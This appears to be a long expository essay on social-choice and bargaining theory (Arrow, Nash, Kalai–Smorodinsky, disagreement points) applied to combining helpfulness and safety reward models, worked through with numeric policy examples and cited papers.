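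A third policy would provide more information. A leads B by 4 points of helpfulness and B leads C by 5, so the ratio of these gaps is 4/5 whatever the unit or zero. But as Roberts explains, comparing the sizes of differences within one person's utility takes at least three options, and under Arrow's independence condition a rule can't use a third option to rank two. Sen's result therefore means that cardinal utilities alone don't avoid Arrow's impossibility. Avoiding it requires a comparison between the parties, a zero, or giving up one of Arrow's conditions.

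### Two conditions called independence

The Nash product violates Arrow's independence condition because its ranking of A and B also depends on d, which acts as a third option. The ratio of A's gain to B's gain, (u(A) − d)/(u(B) − d), stays the same under any change of unit or zero that also applies to d. But suppose the fallback policy at (0, 0) turns out to be less safe than developers believed, and its true safety score is −10. A's product rises to 10 × 12 = 120 and B's only to 6 × 15 = 90, so A now ranks above B even though the scores of A and B haven't changed.

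Nash's fourth axiom is also called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it covers a different change from Arrow's condition. Arrow's condition compares two situations with the same options and different preferences. If everyone ranks x and y as before, the overall ranking of x and y must stay the same, even if opinions of z have changed. Nash's axiom keeps the utilities and d fixed and only removes options. The product therefore satisfies Nash's axiom when policy C is deleted, but violates Arrow's condition when the fallback's score changes.

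The Borda count, a voting method that uses only rankings and no utility numbers, can violate Arrow's condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which three voters rank four candidates, with four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last. One voter puts X first and Y second, and the other two put Y first and X second, so Y beats X by 11 points to 10. If the first voter then moves Y to last place, Y drops to 9 points and loses to X, although the candidates are the same and every voter still ranks X and Y in the same order.

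Arrow may have encouraged the confusion. He illustrated his condition with a candidate who dies after the votes are in, and argued that the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on people's views of the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the set of available candidates changes in this story, but nobody's preferences do. The story therefore illustrates an axiom like Nash's better than it illustrates Arrow's condition. Scholars disagree about whether Arrow mistook one condition for the other.

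The Nash product's breach of Arrow's condition is hard to count as a serious flaw. According to the encyclopedia, there has been surprisingly little argument for the condition in the decades since Arrow published it. Roberts adds that even rules that seem to obey it often rely implicitly on other options. For example, if we know only that one person gains more from a change than each of two others loses, we can't tell whether the total rises or falls without comparing those differences with differences involving other options. Roberts proves that if a rule could use only the order of the differences between the two options at hand, the only alternative to dictatorship would be to give two people equal weight and ignore everyone else. Reward models also rely on other options, because the scores of two responses come from fitting the model to comparisons among a great many others.

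### What a meaningful zero adds

If a developer finds a defensible d and measures each reward from it, the zero is meaningful and only the unit is arbitrary. Measurement theorists call this a *ratio scale*. Hedden and Nebel give mass and length as examples, and contrast them with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the zero is a convention and "twice as hot" has no meaning. Raw Bradley–Terry scores are like Celsius temperatures because their zero is also arbitrary. Roberts describes a meaningful zero as an independent norm with which we can compare a person's level of utility.

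Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, worked out which rules are possible on such scales when the parties' units are unrelated. They considered rankings that don't depend on the units and that satisfy two other conditions. *Weak Pareto* requires a policy that is better for every party to rank higher. *Continuity* requires that tiny changes in the rewards never make the ranking jump. If all rewards are positive, the only rules that qualify are weighted products, u₁^p₁ × … × uₙ^pₙ, with no negative exponents.

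Tripling a reward adds a constant to its logarithm, since log(3u) = log 3 + log u. A rule that doesn't depend on units must therefore give the same ranking after any constants are added to the logarithms. If a certain percentage loss in safety balances a certain percentage gain in helpfulness for one policy, it must do so for every policy. On a graph of log helpfulness against log safety, the lines connecting equally good policies are then straight and parallel. The rule is therefore a weighted sum of logarithms, which gives the same ranking as a weighted product.

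This derivation of the product uses neither Nash's fourth axiom nor a convex feasible set. It therefore also supports choosing B when developers can use only the three pure policies, which Nash's proof doesn't cover. But it requires a complete ranking of all possible combinations of rewards, whereas Nash required only a single choice from each feasible set.

Weak Pareto allows some exponents to be zero, so even when all rewards are positive, a rule could depend on one party's reward alone. Nebel, in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, notes that if the rule must treat the parties alike, only the unweighted product remains, as in the result Endriss gives.

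A reward of exactly zero already causes a problem. Policies at (0, 5) and (0, 8) both have a product of 0, so the rule ranks them equally even though the second is safer and no worse on the other reward. *Strong Pareto* requires the rule to prefer the second. Weymark and Tsui show that when all rewards are positive, this only requires every exponent to be positive, but once rewards can be zero, no continuous rule whose ranking is independent of the rewards' units can satisfy it.

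Some problems have a natural zero. Pagano and Schlenga (2026), in *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, study how to divide agents into groups when each agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the other members of its group. An agent on its own has nobody to value, so its utility is 0 in any unit. An agent can't gain influence by reporting larger numbers, since rescaling its utilities doesn't change which grouping has the largest product, and it can't move its own zero. Pagano and Schlenga apply Nash welfare only to groupings in which nobody would rather be alone. At least one such grouping always exists, because everyone can stay alone. A learned reward has no natural zero, since the score of an empty response would be another number on the same arbitrary scale.

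### What happens when rewards can be negative

Weymark and Tsui proved that if rewards can take any value, not just positive ones, a continuous ranking that satisfies weak Pareto and ignores each party's unit must again be a dictatorship, meaning that it follows one party. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a shorter proof. For helpfulness and safety, with (0, 0) as the meaningful zero, the proof runs as follows.

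1. Take two outcomes that gain helpfulness and lose safety, such as (1, −1) and (5, −0.2). A change of units turns one into the other and leaves (0, 0) in place, so both must compare with (0, 0) in the same way. They can't all tie with it, because some outcomes of this kind beat others on both rewards. So either all of them are better than (0, 0) or all are worse. The same holds for outcomes that lose helpfulness and gain safety.

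2. Suppose that both kinds were worse. Then a pure loss such as (0, −1) would be worse too, since (1, −0.5) beats it on both rewards and is itself worse than (0, 0). By continuity, (0, −1) would also be worse than an outcome very near zero, such as (−δ, 0) for a small enough δ. By the same argument, (−δ, 0) would be worse than (0, −ε) for some small ε.

3. Now multiply all safety scores by ε. This turns (0, −1) into (0, −ε) and leaves (−δ, 0) unchanged. Since (0, −1) was worse than (−δ, 0), (0, −ε) must now be worse than (−δ, 0), which contradicts step 2.

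4. A mirror-image argument shows that the two kinds can't both be better than (0, 0). So one kind is better and the other worse, and the sign of a single reward settles every comparison with zero.

Nebel then extends the result to comparisons away from zero. Suppose helpfulness decides them. If (2, 0) tied with (1, 0), halving the scores would make (1, 0) tie with (0.5, 0). Repeated halving would extend the tie down to (0, 0), but any gain in helpfulness is supposed to beat (0, 0). More helpfulness must therefore always win, and similar reasoning shows that no loss of safety can outweigh it, so a rise of 0.001 in helpfulness would justify a drop of 1,000 in safety.

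Dropping continuity helps only a little. In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel describes a ranking that compares outcomes by the product of their rewards when they have the same pattern of signs, and otherwise by a fixed order of the patterns. It has no dictator and satisfies strong Pareto. But it has to put "helpfulness down, safety up" above or below "helpfulness up, safety down", so it can't be symmetric between the two rewards.

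When rewards can be negative, no rule can treat them alike, ignore their units and respect weak Pareto all at once. Treating the rewards alike would make (1, −1) tie with (−1, 1). If units don't matter, doubling the helpfulness scores, listed first, preserves the tie, so (2, −1) would tie with (−2, 1). But (−2, 1) must also tie with its mirror image, (1, −2). So (2, −1) would tie with (1, −2), which violates weak Pareto because (2, −1) is better on both rewards.

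Nebel doubts that we should insist on continuity, since an ethical ranking may well be sensitive to small measurement errors, and jumps at zero seem reasonable if zero is special. This defence is less convincing for reward models, because their scores are estimates. An error that moved a reward from 0.01 to −0.01 could drop a policy below many others. Hedden and Nebel find such jumps too extreme for most concepts with several criteria.

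Nash avoided the problem by never ranking outcomes that leave a party below d. A negotiator would refuse such a deal, so the rule only has to choose among the remaining outcomes. The Nash bargaining solution can therefore be used even when some rewards are negative, as long as some policy scores at least d on every reward. If no policy does, it gives no guidance.

The problem remains when only some of the rewards have a natural zero. A test suite has one, because a program can pass no tests, but a learned score for clarity doesn't. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about criteria on different types of scale that we can't compare with one another. If each criterion can take any value, positive or negative, a continuous rule that meets the usual conditions must ignore all but one group of comparable criteria.

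### Do arbitrary units really require a product?

Hedden and Nebel doubt that the arbitrariness of units justifies the invariance conditions in these theorems. They imagine two observers who write down the length, width and height of some objects, with one observer's numbers all double the other's. The observers may agree about the objects' sizes but measure in different units, one in inches and the other in half-inches. Or they may use the same unit and disagree about the sizes. The standard framework contains only the numbers, so it treats a change of unit and a real difference in size alike.

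B, at (6, 5), has a larger product than A, at (10, 2). Suppose two new policies are as helpful as A and B but have a hundredth of their safety scores *in the same unit*, which puts them at (10, 0.02) and (6, 0.05). The less helpful policy still has the larger product, 0.3 against 0.2, although the difference in safety has shrunk from 3 points to 0.03. Ranking it higher would be right if the scores had shrunk because of a new unit. But if both policies really are almost at the safety baseline, a developer might reasonably take the four extra points of helpfulness.

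On this view, a rule may depend on real quantities as long as changing the scale used to measure them doesn't change its result. A weighted sum can meet this condition if its weight is an exchange rate, such as two points of helpfulness per point of safety, and developers convert the rate whenever they change a unit. Hedden and Nebel consider this general approach the most promising way around the impossibility theorems, and it avoids Arrow's theorem just as well. But it doesn't determine the rate, so a developer would have to set it by judgement or collect data on that trade-off directly.

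## What does the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution do differently?

The range of achievable scores can also set an exchange rate between two rewards. In the running example, no policy scores above 10 on helpfulness or above 8 on safety. With the disagreement point d at (0, 0), half of the greatest possible gain is therefore 5 points of helpfulness or 4 points of safety, and changing the units doesn't change what counts as half. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) gives axioms for a two-party solution that measures gains this way.

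The solution needs an *ideal point*, which lists the highest level each reward could reach if developers maximised it alone, using only policies that leave no party below d. Write bᵢ for the ideal level of party i. A policy then gives party i the fraction

(uᵢ − dᵢ) / (bᵢ − dᵢ)

of its greatest possible gain. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* is the point on the Pareto frontier where every party gets the same fraction. On a graph, a straight line from d to the ideal point leaves the feasible set there. When developers have only a few separate policies, the line may miss all of them, so a more general version picks the policy whose smallest fraction is largest:

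maximise over policies: minᵢ (uᵢ − dᵢ) / (bᵢ − dᵢ).

Here are policies A, B and C again, with d at (0, 0) and the ideal point at (10, 8):

| Policy | Helpfulness, safety | Fractions | Smallest fraction | Smallest fraction after adding 10 to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2 | 1.00, 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.67** |
| B | 6, 5 | 0.60, 0.63 | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| C | 1, 8 | 0.10, 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

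The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects B on the original scores. If developers can mix policies, it sends 1/31 of prompts to A and the rest to B, and each reward achieves 61% of its possible gain. The Nash solution sent 1/12 of prompts to A, so the two rules nearly agree here.

Tripling the safety scores triples both the gain and the greatest possible gain, so the fractions don't change. In effect, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution applies the isoelastic family's minimum rule to fractions instead of raw gains. Quadrupling safety changed the winner from B to A under the plain minimum, but B still wins when the rule uses fractions.

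### When better options leave a party worse off

Suppose developers can mix three policies that score (20, 0), (0, 20) and (15, 15) on helpfulness and safety, with d at (0, 0). Both rules choose (15, 15). A new training method then adds a fourth policy at (20, 14). All the earlier options remain available, and the best available safety at any given level of helpfulness is at least as high as before.

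The Nash solution moves to the new policy because 20 × 14 = 280 is greater than 15 × 15 = 225. Safety falls from 15 to 14 even though the options for safety have improved. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution mixes the new policy with the policy at (0, 20) and reaches about 15.4 on both rewards.

The Nash solution violates *individual monotonicity* here. As Kıbrıs states it, this condition requires that a party not get less when the feasible set grows and the ideal levels of all the *other* parties stay the same. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's fourth axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, with this condition and kept the other three. For two parties, only their solution satisfies all four axioms.

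1. Rescale so that d is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). The solution is now a point with equal coordinates, (z, z). In the policy example, z is about 0.61.

2. Consider a smaller feasible set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (z, z) and (0, 1). It lies inside the real one, provided that developers can always make a policy worse on one reward. It is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require any rule to choose (z, z) from it.

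3. Expand the small set to the real one. The ideal point is still (1, 1), so by individual monotonicity neither party may drop below z. Since (z, z) is on the real frontier, no other point gives both parties at least z.

Nash's proof starts with a larger set of options than the bargaining problem contains and removes the extra ones, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky proof starts with a smaller set and adds the missing ones. Each proof therefore needs an axiom about how the solution should respond when the set changes in that way.

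The drawback of the change is that deleting an unused policy can alter the solution, which Nash's fourth axiom rules out. If developers delete policy C, the best safety score falls from 8 to 5, so the ideal point moves to (10, 5). The Kalai–Smorodinsky mix of A and B then goes from 3% A to 40% A, and its rewards change from about (6.1, 4.9) to (7.6, 3.8), although neither mix uses C.

The example also shows the limits of individual monotonicity. Adding C to a set with only A and B lowers helpfulness from 7.6 to 6.1, which the axiom allows because C raises safety's ideal level.

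Which axiom is more attractive depends on what the parties are. If they are groups of users, a developer would find it hard to explain to one group why a better model serves it worse. If they are helpfulness and safety, a developer might gladly give up one of 15 safety points for five more helpfulness points, as the Nash solution does.

### Dividing a pie

The two solutions also respond differently to a reward that levels off. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two parties divide a pie. One gets a share x and values it at x, and the other values the rest at √(1 − x). This is mathematically the same as the earlier tariff negotiation. Either party could get the whole pie, so the ideal point is (1, 1), and d is (0, 0).

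The Nash solution maximises x√(1 − x). Squaring this doesn't move the peak, so we can maximise x²(1 − x) instead. Its slope, 2x − 3x², is zero at x = 2/3.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalises the fractions, so x = √(1 − x). Squaring gives x² + x − 1 = 0, and the positive root is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

The party whose utility is the square root of its share gets 33% of the pie under Nash and 38% under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Economists call such a party risk-averse, because it prefers half the pie for certain to a coin toss for all of it. If both parties valued the pie in proportion to their shares, each solution would give them half. So the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still penalises risk aversion, but less than Nash does. Kıbrıs reports that under both solutions a party does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

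The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is scale invariant. Doubling the second party's utility would also double that party's ideal level, so x would stay at 0.618. Garrido-Merchán is therefore mistaken in concluding that the solution gives up scale invariance to gain monotonicity.

A nonlinear change to a reward can alter the choice under both rules. In *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019) use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to tune systems with four to nine competing objectives, and find that taking the logarithm of one objective noticeably moves the chosen compromise. To avoid this, they replace each score with its rank among the available options and maximise the worst rank. This method picks B from A, B and C even if the rewards are stretched or shifted. But a rank depends on the other available options, so adding many slight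 variants of one policy could change the result.

### What stays arbitrary

The last column of the first table shows that the result still depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every safety score while d stays at (0, 0) moves the ideal point to (10, 18). A's safety fraction rises from 0.25 to 0.67, and A wins. As with the Nash product, raising every safety score by the same amount favours the least safe policy.

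The effect is somewhat weaker than under Nash bargaining, though. With mixing allowed, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sends 41% of prompts to A after this shift, while Nash bargaining sends all of them. If we add 10 to helpfulness instead, maximizing the product selects C instead of B, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still selects B.

Adding the same large constant k to both rewards turns the Nash product into the sum. It turns the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule into something else. With d at (0, 0), each fraction becomes

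(uᵢ + k) / (bᵢ + k) = 1 − (bᵢ − uᵢ) / (bᵢ + k).

When k is much larger than the rewards, the denominators are nearly equal. The rule then selects the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall from the ideal point, where each shortfall is bᵢ − uᵢ. Statisticians call such a shortfall *regret* and the rule *minimax regret*. The shortfalls are in raw units, so units matter again. With k = 100, B wins on the original scores, but C wins if safety is quadrupled before the constant is added.

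The ideal point is also a problem because one extreme policy can move it. Suppose developers train a policy D that complies with every request, harmful or not, and scores (30, 0). The ideal point moves to (30, 8). B's helpfulness fraction falls from 0.6 to 0.2, while A's smallest fraction is still 0.25, so A now wins. D's smallest fraction is 0, and nobody would deploy it. Under the Nash product, B still wins if only the four pure policies are available.

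If D scored −1 on safety, it would fall below d, and the standard definition of the ideal point would exclude it. Kıbrıs mentions a variant that takes each party's best level from the whole feasible set, which would include D.

For learned rewards, the ideal point is also hard to measure. Developers have to do an extra training run for each reward, training a policy on that reward model alone. The policy may get a score that comes from errors in the reward model and that no good policy could reach. The drift penalty limits this, but it also makes the ideal point depend on the penalty's strength.

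### Three or more parties

With three parties, the line from d to the ideal point can miss the frontier. *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (Roth, 1979) gives an example. Let the rewards be helpfulness, safety and clarity, with d at (0, 0, 0). Developers can mix the fallback with two policies, P at (0, 1, 1) and Q at (1, 0, 1). Each reward can reach 1, so the ideal point is (1, 1, 1).

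Any mixture's clarity equals its helpfulness plus its safety. All three can be equal only if they are all zero, so the rule of equal fractions selects the fallback. An even mix of P and Q gives (0.5, 0.5, 1), which is higher on all three.

The max-min version does choose that even mix. But if developers could also lower clarity at will, a policy at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would have the same smallest fraction, so max-min would rank the two policies equally, even though the even mix is better.

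Imai (1983) analysed a fix called *leximin* in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*. Leximin maximises the smallest fraction, breaks ties by maximising the second smallest, and so on. It picks (0.5, 0.5, 1) over (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and its choice is always on the Pareto frontier.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can't satisfy individual monotonicity in full, because Roth proved that no symmetric and Pareto optimal rule can. His proof uses only *restricted monotonicity*, the weaker condition that nobody loses when the feasible set grows and the whole ideal point stays the same. In the example, every point on the frontier has clarity 1, so a Pareto optimal rule must give clarity 1. Suppose the feasible set grows to include every combination of rewards between 0 and 1 that adds up to at most 2. The larger set is symmetric, so a symmetric and Pareto optimal rule must choose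 (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). Clarity falls from 1 to 2/3 even though the ideal point stays the same.

Treating some parties as more important doesn't resolve the conflict either. Garcia-Segarra and Gines-Vilar (2015) proved in *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* that it remains without the symmetry axiom.

Imai therefore kept a narrower kind of monotonicity, which protects a party only if the new options leave the combinations available to the *other* parties unchanged. In Roth's example, helpfulness and safety could add up to at most 1 before the expansion and could both reach 1 afterwards, so this condition doesn't protect clarity. A team that adds a third reward model therefore loses much of what made the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution attractive for two.

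### One predictor for several groups

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, apply the solution to a machine learning problem in which one predictor has to serve several groups of people. They measure a predictor f by its average loss on each group g, written R_g(f), where lower is better. They compare it with a baseline predictor f₀, such as one that always guesses the average, and with f_g*, the best predictor for that group alone. The *relative improvement* for group g is

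ρ_g(f) = (R_g(f₀) − R_g(f)) / (R_g(f₀) − R_g(f_g*)).

The method picks the predictor whose smallest relative improvement across groups is largest. If we count a group's utility as minus its loss, the baseline gives the disagreement point, the group-specific predictors give the ideal point, and the method is exactly the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. For more than two groups, the method uses leximin.

The method doesn't need to randomise between predictors if the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters and the set of allowed parameters is closed, bounded and convex. Averaging the parameters of two models then gives a model that does at least as well for every group as tossing a coin between them. Linear regression meets these conditions, but large neural networks generally don't. Han and colleagues leave open how to handle heavily parameterised models and how to compute leximin efficiently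 for many groups.

They prove that if the baseline is among the available predictors, no group ends up worse off than under the baseline. The baseline has a relative improvement of 0 for every group, so the highest achievable minimum across groups can't be negative. They also prove that, when learning from limited data under standard conditions, the shortfall from the best possible result shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples per group. But the bound is also divided by the smallest improvement available to any group. If the baseline is already almost ideal for one group, that group's estimated relative improvement is mostly noise. The same would happen with a reward that the fallback policy had nearly maximised.

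#### Income in North Dakota

Han and colleagues predict the incomes of full-time workers from the 2018 American Community Survey. In North Dakota, knowing a worker's age improves predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret gives non-white workers a relative improvement of 82% and white workers −74%, so white workers would be better off with a model that ignored age. Maximising the smallest relative improvement gives both groups 57%.

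This happens because minimax regret balances the two groups' shortfalls in raw units. As a rough calculation, if the greatest possible improvement is 1 unit for white workers and 10 units for non-white workers, white workers fall short of their ideal by 1.74 units and non-white workers by 1.8 units (18% of 10). The two shortfalls are nearly equal, even though white workers could gain at most 1 unit.

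Large differences of this kind are common. Han and colleagues tried 400 combinations of state, grouping (by sex or race) and predictive feature. The two groups' possible improvements were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of cases, and differed by more than a factor of two in 26%. When they predicted men's and women's incomes in North Dakota from education, minimax regret gave women 58% and men −28%.

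The example is a good argument against minimax regret but a weaker one for ignoring units. Both groups' losses are errors in predicting the same quantity, so they have a common unit. In the rough units above, white workers gain about 1.3 and non-white workers lose about 2.5 when minimax regret is replaced by equal fractions. Han and colleagues reply that a unit of error need not mean the same to groups whose incomes are not equally predictable. Rewards for helpfulness and safety have no common unit, so equal fractions are easier to defend there. The example also doesn't favour Kalai–Smorodinsky over Nash, since the Nash solution doesn't depend on units either and leaves nobody below the baseline.

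#### Choosing by axioms

Han and colleagues choose among rules by comparing the axioms each one satisfies. In the table below, *strong monotonicity* means that nobody loses when the feasible set grows.

| Rule | Always on the Pareto frontier | Scale invariance | Individual monotonicity | Strong monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky (equal fractions) | Yes, with leximin for three or more groups | Yes | Yes for two groups, weakened for more | No |
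| Nash (largest product of gains) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Egalitarian (equal gains over d) | Not always | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal loss (equal regret) | Not always | No | No | Only if the ideal point stays fixed |

They don't claim that one rule is best everywhere. For example, the egalitarian rule suits someone who cares most about strong monotonicity and accepts that the result depends on the units of each reward.

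The result also depends on the baseline, and Han and colleagues say that a different baseline defines a different problem. They recommend a simple, interpretable default, fixed in advance, such as the average outcome. An existing model can also be the baseline if it clearly represents the situation before the change. They advise against using a model that already balances the groups, because its distance from each group's ideal partly reflects an earlier compromise, and a group that likes this compromise has no reason to bargain. By that standard, a reference policy already tuned for both helpfulness and safety is a doubtful choice of d.

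### Letting the application choose the rule

Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) leave the choice of rule to testing in *Beyond Predictions*. Their framework learns a reward function, with values between 0 and 1, for each party affected by a decision. A separate model predicts the outcome of each possible action, and the framework uses these predictions to calculate each party's expected reward for that action. A compromise rule then picks the action. The candidate rules include the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the plain minimum, *proportional fairness* (the Nash product with d at zero) and a rule that minimises the straight-line distance to the ideal point.

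They tried the framework on two data sets. One covers loans, where a bank, an applicant and a regulator have a stake in whether the applicant gets the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing. The other comes from a trial of home visits for infants, where the parties are a healthcare provider, a policy maker and a parent. In the loan case, strategies that only predicted outcomes or served one party tended to be more accurate, but they did worse on fairness between demographic groups and recommended a narrower range of actions. Better predictive models and more data did not clearly change how the compromise rules compared. Giving the parties more self-interested preferences increased the conflict between performance and fairness.

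These results support compromise in general more than any particular rule. The rewards were hand-written guesses about what a typical bank or parent wants, with random noise added, so we can learn little from them about how real stakeholders would judge the decisions. Putting every reward on a scale from 0 to 1 isn't neutral either, because it sets the exchange rate between parties for the plain minimum and the distance rule, and for proportional fairness it also sets the zero.

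The framework scores each rule on measures such as accuracy, fairness and profit. It rescales each measure so that the best rule gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then picks the rule with the highest weighted sum, using weights that the user supplies. The choice between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky can therefore depend on which other rules are in the pool, because the best and worst scores set each measure's scale. Suppose one rule scores 0.8 and 0.5 on two equally weighted measures and another scores 0.7 and 0.6. With only these two rules in the pool, they tie. Adding a third rule that scores 0.2 and 0.4 makes the second rule win, while adding one that scores 0.6 and 0 instead makes the first rule win.

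## Where should the disagreement point be put?

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both measure gains from the disagreement point d, but neither determines where d should be. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face the same difficulty with moral theories, which "bargain" only metaphorically. They conclude that the task is simply to pick a d that makes the resulting rule good.

Suppose two parties can trade reward point for point and have 14 points to divide. The Nash solution gives each party its disagreement level plus half of whatever is left. With d at (0, 0), both get 7. With d at (8, 2), only 4 points are left to share, so they get 10 and 4. Raising one party's disagreement level by a point gives that party half a point more and the other half a point less.

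Some errors in d don't change the selected point, however. In the running example, with mixing allowed, d = (0, 0) and d = (4, 3) both select (6.33, 4.75). On that stretch of the frontier, four points of helpfulness trade for three points of safety, and the Nash solution keeps the two gains over d in the same 4:3 ratio. Moving d from (0, 0) to (4, 3) reduces both gains but preserves their ratio, so the solution stays the same. A developer therefore needs to get the balance of d between the parties right, more than its overall level.

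### The reference policy's expected reward

An obvious candidate is the score of the model before reward training. Write π for the policy being trained and π_ref for the reference policy. The disagreement level is

dᵢ = E[ rᵢ(x, y) ], with prompts x from the training set and responses y from π_ref,

and party i's gain is the average over prompts of

E[ rᵢ(x, y) with y from π ] − E[ rᵢ(x, y) with y from π_ref ].

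Comparisons leave an unknown constant in the scores for each prompt. This constant appears once in each term, so it cancels, even if it differs between prompts. Because d is in the same units as the reward, this choice also removes the effect of rescaling. It takes little work, since a developer only has to sample responses from an existing model and score them.

The drawback is that the reference policy's balance between the objectives now affects the result. Here are the three policies again, measured from two reference policies. The first, at (5, 1), is fairly helpful but hardly safe, and the second, at (0, 4.8), is cautious but useless.

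| Policy | Helpfulness, safety | Gains over (5, 1) | Product | Gains over (0, 4.8) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2 | 5, 1 | **5** | 10, −2.8 | not eligible |
| B | 6, 5 | 1, 4 | 4 | 6, 0.2 | 1.2 |
| C | 1, 8 | −4, 7 | not eligible | 1, 3.2 | **3.2** |

The helpful reference policy leads to A, the most helpful option, and the cautious one leads to C, the safest. Measured from the helpful policy's scores of (5, 1), A has five times B's helpfulness gain and a quarter of its safety gain, so A has the larger product of gains. Measured from the cautious policy's scores of (0, 4.8), B has almost no safety gain, and C has 16 times as much. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also A in the first case and C in the second. If the options can be mixed, the two Nash solutions are closer together but still differ, at about (8.2, 3.4) with the helpful policy and (3.2, 6.7) with the cautious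 one.

Setting the disagreement point d at the reference policy's rewards gives the most to whichever objective the earlier training already served well. That is fine if the developer wants to keep the old balance and improve on it. But if the reference policy is unsafe only because its fine-tuning data contained few dangerous requests, there is no reason to let that accident determine the balance between objectives.

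### The worst available outcome

A developer could instead measure gains from the bottom:

dᵢ = the lowest uᵢ that any available policy gives.

Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura took a related approach in 1979, in work that gave the *Nash social welfare function* its name. Their function multiplies people's gains over an outcome that is among the worst imaginable for everyone. This choice of d gives nobody an advantage from the status quo, and almost every outcome leaves everyone above d, so the rule can rank nearly anything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version, the anti-utopia point, sets d at each party's own worst level, even if no single option is that bad for everyone.

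The weakness is that an option nobody would choose can decide the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker who is torn between two kinds of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. The four applications have these values:

| Application | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
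| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat application, the lowest values are 10 and 0, so d = (10, 0). Eradication then has the largest product, 5 × 9 = 45, while the other two options score zero. With the rat application, d falls to (−50, 0). Cash transfers now score 60 × 10 = 600 and eradication 65 × 9 = 585, so the grant-maker switches to cash transfers because of a proposal that neither theory favors. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take such cases as a reason to use the lowest levels on the Pareto frontier instead, which the rat application can't affect.

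The problem would be serious for reward models. The worst available policy writes something like gibberish, and reward models are trained on few comparisons that show how gibberish should be scored. If the lowest helpfulness score happened to be −1,000 and the lowest safety score 0, the gains in helpfulness would be 1,010, 1,006 and 1,001. These differ by less than 1%, so the safety scores would determine the choice and C would win.

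A low enough d can override the exponents that express priorities. Suppose a person has 99% credence in a theory that prefers option 1 and 1% credence in a theory that prefers option 2, and each theory assigns 1 to its preferred option and 0 to the other. With d at (0, 0), the Nash solution is a lottery that picks option 1 with 99% probability. With d at (−100, 0), it picks option 2 with certainty, according to a general condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive. They say it is unclear whether real cases meet this condition, since that depends on how one sets d.

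According to Binois and colleagues, the standard choice in engineering is the *nadir point*, which consists of the lowest level of each reward on the frontier. In the running example, the nadir is (1, 2), and the Nash solution is then exactly B, even when developers can mix policies. But the nadir still depends on how extreme the policies on the frontier are.

### Letting one party decide at random

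Another fallback is a lottery. If the parties fail to agree, the lottery picks one of them and adopts its favourite policy. Write pⱼ for party j's chance of winning and πⱼ* for the policy that maximises its reward. Then

dᵢ = p₁uᵢ(π₁*) + … + pₙuᵢ(πₙ*).

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the *random dictator* point. It treats parties impartially, with each party's chance of being dictator set by its importance, and it doesn't require a status quo. Because it consists of expected rewards of actual policies, changing a reward's unit or zero changes the point in the same way.

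In the example, the favourites are A and C, so an even lottery between them puts d at (5.5, 5). B is the only eligible pure policy. If mixing is allowed, the Nash solution uses B for 95% of prompts and C for the rest, and reaches (5.75, 5.15). This is only slightly better than the lottery, because an even lottery between two favourites often does nearly as well as a compromise.

This disagreement point does worse when a party's favourite policy is extreme. Add policy D from the previous section, which complies with every request and scores (30, 0). The lottery between D and C has an expected reward of (15.5, 4), which lies on the new frontier, so no mixture improves on it for both parties. The rule therefore selects that lottery, which means tossing a coin for each prompt between a model that complies with everything and one that helps with almost nothing. The nadir point gives the same answer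 here. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that this always happens when two parties choose between two options and d is the worst level for each.

Finding each favourite also takes a separate training run, as finding the ideal point does. If a party has several equally good favourites, the formula doesn't determine which to use. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) handles ties by requiring the winner of the lottery to pick the one that is best for the other party.

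Soileau then uses the lottery repeatedly instead of maximising a product. The method discards every outcome worse than the lottery for either party, finds each party's favourite among the remaining outcomes, takes the midpoint of the two as the new lottery, and starts again. The remaining set at least halves each time, so it shrinks to a single point. In the example this takes two rounds and also ends at (5.75, 5.15).

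Soileau justifies the method partly by Nash's fourth axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, but the method violates it. If developers delete policy A, the favourites are B and C, and the procedure stops at their midpoint, (3.5, 6.5), although (5.75, 5.15) is still available. The axiom applies when d stays fixed as options are removed. If developers compute d from the set of options, the result can depend on unused options, which the axiom rules out.

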